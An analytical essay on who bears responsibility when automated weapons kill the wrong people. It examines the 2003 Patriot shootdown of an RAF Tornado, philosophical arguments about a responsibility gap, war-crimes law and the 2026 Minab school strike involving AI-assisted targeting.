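When a weapon kills the wrong people, their families and governments want to know who was responsible, and automation can make that hard to establish. This problem is older than modern AI. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. The Patriot's computer classifies the objects on its radar, and the crew rely on that classification when they decide whether to fire.

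On 22 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and the navigator. On 2 April two Patriots shot down an American F/A-18C, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The Royal Air Force's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado shows in detail how such a mistake can happen.

### One minute to decide

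The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and destroyed an RAF Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, gives the time from classification to the Tornado's destruction as three minutes.

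People launched this missile. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but "autonomous" here means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

The computer applied its criteria correctly. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It found eight contributory factors in all but did not assign them to particular people, so the last column below gives the group most likely to have been able to prevent each one.

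| Factor | What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered missiles from all over the world | Those who specified and programmed them |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft | The authorities who wrote them |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Army trainers |
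| Battery working alone | Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture | Those who planned the deployment |
| Patriot's identification codes | The battery had not loaded one of the codes that all coalition aircraft used | The battery and its headquarters |
| Tornado's identification equipment | It had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit did not show | Designers and maintainers |
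| Routes and airspace | Planners did not take account of where the Patriots were | Coalition air planners |
| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without working identification | Those who issued them |

Several of these factors were decisive on their own. If the Tornado had sent the encrypted reply, the Patriot would not have classified it as a missile. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's path changed. The Register's summary of the findings mentioned inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology. According to the board, however, the crew were fully trained, and their training had taught them to trust the system.

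That training suited a different war. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots dealt with nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system had misclassified only one sortie in 1,000, crews would have faced about 41 false alarms and nine real attacks, so a habit of firing early would have endangered coalition aircraft far more often than it protected against missiles.

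Caplin (2004), the British defence minister responsible, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Ministry of Defence's summary does not name anyone at fault or mention disciplinary action. The American crew had complied with their rules of engagement, and a British board could not have disciplined them anyway. The board asked British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did. Its other recommendations concerned equipment and procedures, such as a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure. They made later flights safer but left open whether anyone should have noticed beforehand that the criteria were too broad.

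### The argument for a responsibility gap

The Tornado's loss involved fixed settings and ordinary orders, and many people could have foreseen the danger. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning are different, because their makers and operators gradually lose the knowledge and control they need to be responsible for what the machines do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

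Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It has not malfunctioned. It has reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. His argument rests on five premises:

1. Armed forces may use a weapon only if someone can fairly take the blame for the wrongful deaths it causes.
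2. It is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control.
3. The programmers could not foresee or control what the machine did.
4. Neither could the commander who sent it.
5. It makes no sense to blame the machine.

If all five are true, armed forces may not use the weapon, so anyone who wants to defend its use has to reject at least one of them.

### What the programmer could have known

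Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer accepted the risk. And a machine that learns from experience will depart from what they programmed, much as grown children do from what their parents taught them.

The first reason is sound, but it only passes the responsibility to the buyer. The second depends on the weapon continuing to learn after delivery. If the designers stop the learning beforehand, they can test the machine the army will use. They still can't predict each decision, but they don't have to. The people who set the Patriot's criteria did not need to foresee one particular Tornado to ask what else might descend quickly towards a battery. A company that skips a test that would have revealed a fault is to blame for the consequences, however complicated the software is.

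### The commander who sends an unpredictable weapon

The usual reply to the fourth premise is that the commander is responsible for the decision to deploy an unpredictable weapon. Someone who releases a tiger in a park can't predict whom it will attack, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Knowing that the weapon is unpredictable makes the commander's decision worse.

Sparrow partly anticipates this. He accepts that commanders are responsible for artillery shells that go astray, but he thinks this responsibility doesn't extend to deaths caused by a machine that chooses targets for its own reasons. He likens such a machine to a child soldier, who makes real choices without being fully responsible for them. The comparison weakens his argument, because most people blame whoever armed the child and sent him to fight. The comparison also doesn't fit present weapons, which match sensor readings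 against criteria that people chose and have no reasons of their own for killing prisoners.

Still, the reply shows only that the commander is responsible for taking the risk. Suppose tests show that a weapon mistakes a civilian van for a missile launcher once in 200 attacks. Over 100 attacks, the chance of at least one mistake is about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). If every available alternative made more mistakes and the mission was important enough, the commander may have been right to use the weapon, even in the attack that killed a family. If a safer weapon was available, the commander is to blame for those deaths.

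The remaining gap is therefore fairly small, consisting of deaths that result from a reasonable risk or from faults that nobody could have found. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that what matters about such deaths is whether the risk was fairly distributed, and that the public has a duty to regulate how manufacturers design and build these weapons. This is reasonable but incomplete, because the regulators would work for the attacking state, and the civilians who bear much of the risk would have no say in the acceptable failure rate.

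The reply also depends on the commander knowing about the risk. An officer who receives a certified weapon without its test results can't judge how often it will fail. Responsibility then lies with the officials who approved the weapon or withheld the results. The officer's signature on a control directive, or in Arkin's responsibility advisor, would not shift that responsibility to the officer or satisfy the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

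### Blaming a machine, or blaming nobody

Few people dispute the fifth premise. Sparrow argues that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, so taking a faulty drone out of service is closer to repair than to punishment. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status, "electronic persons", for the most sophisticated robots. The law already treats companies as persons for some purposes, but a company has money to pay damages and directors whom shareholders can dismiss. A drone has no money or directors, and blaming it would mainly help the people who sent it.

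That leaves the first premise, that someone must be able to take the blame. Sparrow argues that respect for the people killed requires this, because using a weapon when nobody is responsible for its killings treats their deaths as unimportant. But armed forces already use weapons that sometimes fail through nobody's fault, such as a shell with a hidden defect, and few people think this makes it wrong to use any artillery.

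Respect for the dead may require a state to investigate a death, explain it to the family, pay compensation and correct the fault, all of which it can do without finding anyone guilty. If the premise required only that somebody answer for the death in this way, it would be more plausible, and states could meet it even for a machine that learns. They often fail to do so, but for political reasons that have little to do with how the weapon works.

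### Crimes that require intent or knowledge

Criminal law sets a high bar for blaming individuals. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person normally commits a war crime only with intent and knowledge. For a result such as a civilian's death, the person must have meant to cause it or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events.

Suppose the commander in the launcher case authorises an immediate strike despite the 20% chance that ten civilians are in the building, and they die. The commander neither wanted the deaths nor knew they would happen. A prosecutor could charge the commander with the separate crime of launching a disproportionate attack, but would have to prove that the commander knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The engineer who designed the aircraft's system for estimating whether the building was occupied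 would be even harder to convict.

Other courts have accepted a lower standard of fault. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway, so this standard could cover an officer who sends a weapon into a crowded town after reading a report that it can't tell soldiers from civilians there, but it would not cover an officer who carelessly never read the report.

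Armed forces can discipline their own members for carelessness. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The following year the Pentagon announced that it had disciplined 16 service members, with measures including suspensions and reprimands. It brought no criminal charges, saying they had not meant to hit a hospital.

### Commanders, states and manufacturers

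Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders are criminally responsible for their forces' crimes if they knew, or should have known, about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Proving that a commander should have known is much easier than proving intent. But the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. If a drone mistakes civilians for soldiers, the doctrine therefore doesn't apply to its commander, as it would if operators had used the drone to murder them.

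Armed forces also use "responsibility" in a wider sense. The revised American targeting doctrine, as NDTV reported, makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use. Failing in this responsibility can end an officer's career, but it isn't in itself a crime.

State responsibility suits complicated systems better than individual responsibility does. Under the 1907 Hague Convention and Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation, where appropriate, for violations of the laws of war, so nobody has to work out which of a hundred contributors made the decisive mistake. But there must be a violation, and an honest mistake by forces that took every feasible precaution may not be one. Victims also have few ways to enforce a claim, because a state is usually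 immune in other countries' courts.

In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a highly automated air-defence system. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

Some of the families had also sued the government and the companies that built Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992. It held that the law bars claims against the government for its forces' combat activities in wartime and the same policy protects the manufacturers. In peacetime, a company that sells a dangerous product may have to pay the people it injures, which gives it a reason to find faults early, but this pressure is mostly absent in war.

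American suppliers have another defence. Since 1988 they have generally been immune from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government. The disclosure requirement gives suppliers a reason to report what their tests reveal, but a supplier that never ran a test has nothing to disclose. Governments could address this by specifying the tests in the contract and requiring the supplier to pay if it skips them.

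### TNO's division of responsibility

Elands and colleagues at TNO would divide responsibility before anything goes wrong. The legislature would be responsible for the ethical goal function and the commander for the mission goal function. The manufacturer would be responsible for building a system that follows both, and would have to test it before deployment against the ethical function and a variety of missions and scenarios supplied by the military. If the system later behaved unlawfully, a court would decide who was accountable, using evidence and explanations from the commander, the manufacturer and the system.

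This would make some disputes much easier to settle. Suppose the launcher aircraft strikes at once and kills ten people. If the legislature had set *w*, the weight on each civilian killed by the strike, at 3, waiting should have scored 4 and striking 2.5. The strike would then have gone against the weights, so the court would start with the manufacturer. If *w* was 1, the strike was consistent with the weights, and the court would look at the people who set them. Investigators of the Tornado's loss had no such record of what the Patriot's criteria were supposed to achieve.

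The scheme is weaker when the legislature is at fault. Many constitutions protect members of parliament from prosecution for how they vote, so a court could perhaps strike down an unlawful goal function, but only voters could punish the members who passed it.

The scheme also covers too few people. The causes of the Tornado's loss included a delayed shipment, a poorly planned flight route and a hidden fault in another country's aircraft. None of these was the responsibility of a legislator, a commander writing a goal function or the Patriot's manufacturer. To work, the scheme would also have to cover the people who train crews, maintain equipment and supply data.

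A court should also be cautious about the system's own explanation, because the manufacturer writes the software that produces it. The court should rely first on the recorded sensor data, the probability estimates and the scores for each option. An independent expert could then rerun the decision.

Even a perfect record might not lead to a conviction. If the legislature chose a defensible weight, the commander set a reasonable value for the launcher, and the aircraft calculated correctly, a court could find that nobody broke the law, even though ten people died. The scheme would at least show which choices led to their deaths, so that the public could demand different ones.

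### Who has to justify an override

Under the scheme, anyone who vetoes or aborts a plan derived from the goal functions may have to justify that decision to judicial authorities. This rule could undermine the rest of the scheme.

The rule has a good purpose. If officers could override a machine and carry out an attack it had blocked, without explaining why, the legislature's values would constrain only the machines.

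But an officer who lets the plan proceed does not have to justify anything at the time. Suppose the launcher aircraft keeps its radio link and, with *w* at 1, proposes to strike immediately. A commander who makes it wait reduces the expected deaths from 2.5 to 2.0 but may have to explain the decision to a judge, while one who approves the strike can point to the goal function if the building turns out to be full. A careful officer who cares about their career might well approve.

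The Patriot case suggests this worry is realistic. Holding fire a little longer would probably have saved the Tornado, but doctrine, training and the rules of engagement encouraged the crew to shoot. Under TNO's rule, the prospect of a legal inquiry would have given them another reason to fire. An exception for malfunctions would not have helped, because the computer was working as designed. A crew has little chance of finding out in one minute whether a strange result comes from a fault, a bad instruction or a real threat.

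Elands and colleagues could reply that having to justify a decision is not a punishment, and that holding fire can also get people killed, as breaking off the attack would in the launcher case.

A better rule would require a second person's approval before anyone uses force that the machine has refused, as Arkin's governor does. It would let people hold fire when the machine recommends firing, without explaining themselves first or being punished for an honest mistake. Reviewers would later examine these refusals along with a random sample of approvals, so that people have less reason to approve a plan just to avoid questions.

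This would let some lawful targets escape, but a commander can often order the strike later and can't undo it once it has happened. Missile defence is the main exception. If the Tornado had been a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited might have died. In missile defence, reviewing the crew cannot make up for overly broad criteria, so those who set the criteria should bear more of the responsibility.

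### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, including around 120 schoolchildren, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Other reports give somewhat different totals.

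The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that a preliminary American military inquiry found the United States at fault. The Trump administration had first tried to blame Iran, but analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran doesn't have. Israel said it had no role, and two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had checked or discussed the target with their forces beforehand.

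The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously. According to Bloomberg's account, summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had since been added, and satellite images showed changes going back almost a decade. An analyst reportedly noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

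The pace of the campaign made people less likely to notice a mistake. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also draws on Bloomberg. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

AI had a part in the wider targeting process. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps planners prepare target lists. With it, work that had once taken hours took minutes. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which conducted the strike, said that people kept the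 final authority over what to attack and when.

The evidence suggests that people relied too much on AI, though it does not show that AI chose the school. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company later enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

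Another account puts more of the blame on senior officers. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of speed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This is hard to reconcile fully with the idea that staff were waiting for software to alert them. The difference matters for responsibility because someone who never saw a warning may have been careless, while someone who saw it and carried on may have been reckless.

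In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. In its view, those responsible knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission also described intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is a different explanation from an old database entry, but either would have required proper verification.

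"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would normally have to prove more than recklessness. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court. The White House dismissed the findings, and President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. Even if that is true, attackers also have a duty to verify their targets. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), Sarah Yager, the group's Washington director, said the preliminary findings showed a violation that was more than "a blameless mistake".

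The responsibility gap does not explain why nobody has publicly answered for Minab, because no machine learned something unforeseeable and acted on it. If the reports are accurate, identifiable people failed to correct a database, cut the staff who might have caught the error, and approved the target. TNO's scheme would also be hard to apply to this case, since it assigns nobody responsibility for the data.

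The main obstacle so far has been the government's silence. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. In May, Cooper said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Pentagon leaders intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. News coverage in the weeks after the elections showed no sign of its release.

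A provision in the House of Representatives' draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials have said privately that the investigation has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said publicly in October that it was still going on. A fixed date would be harder to avoid, because the Pentagon currently decides when the investigation is complete and therefore when the 30 days begin.
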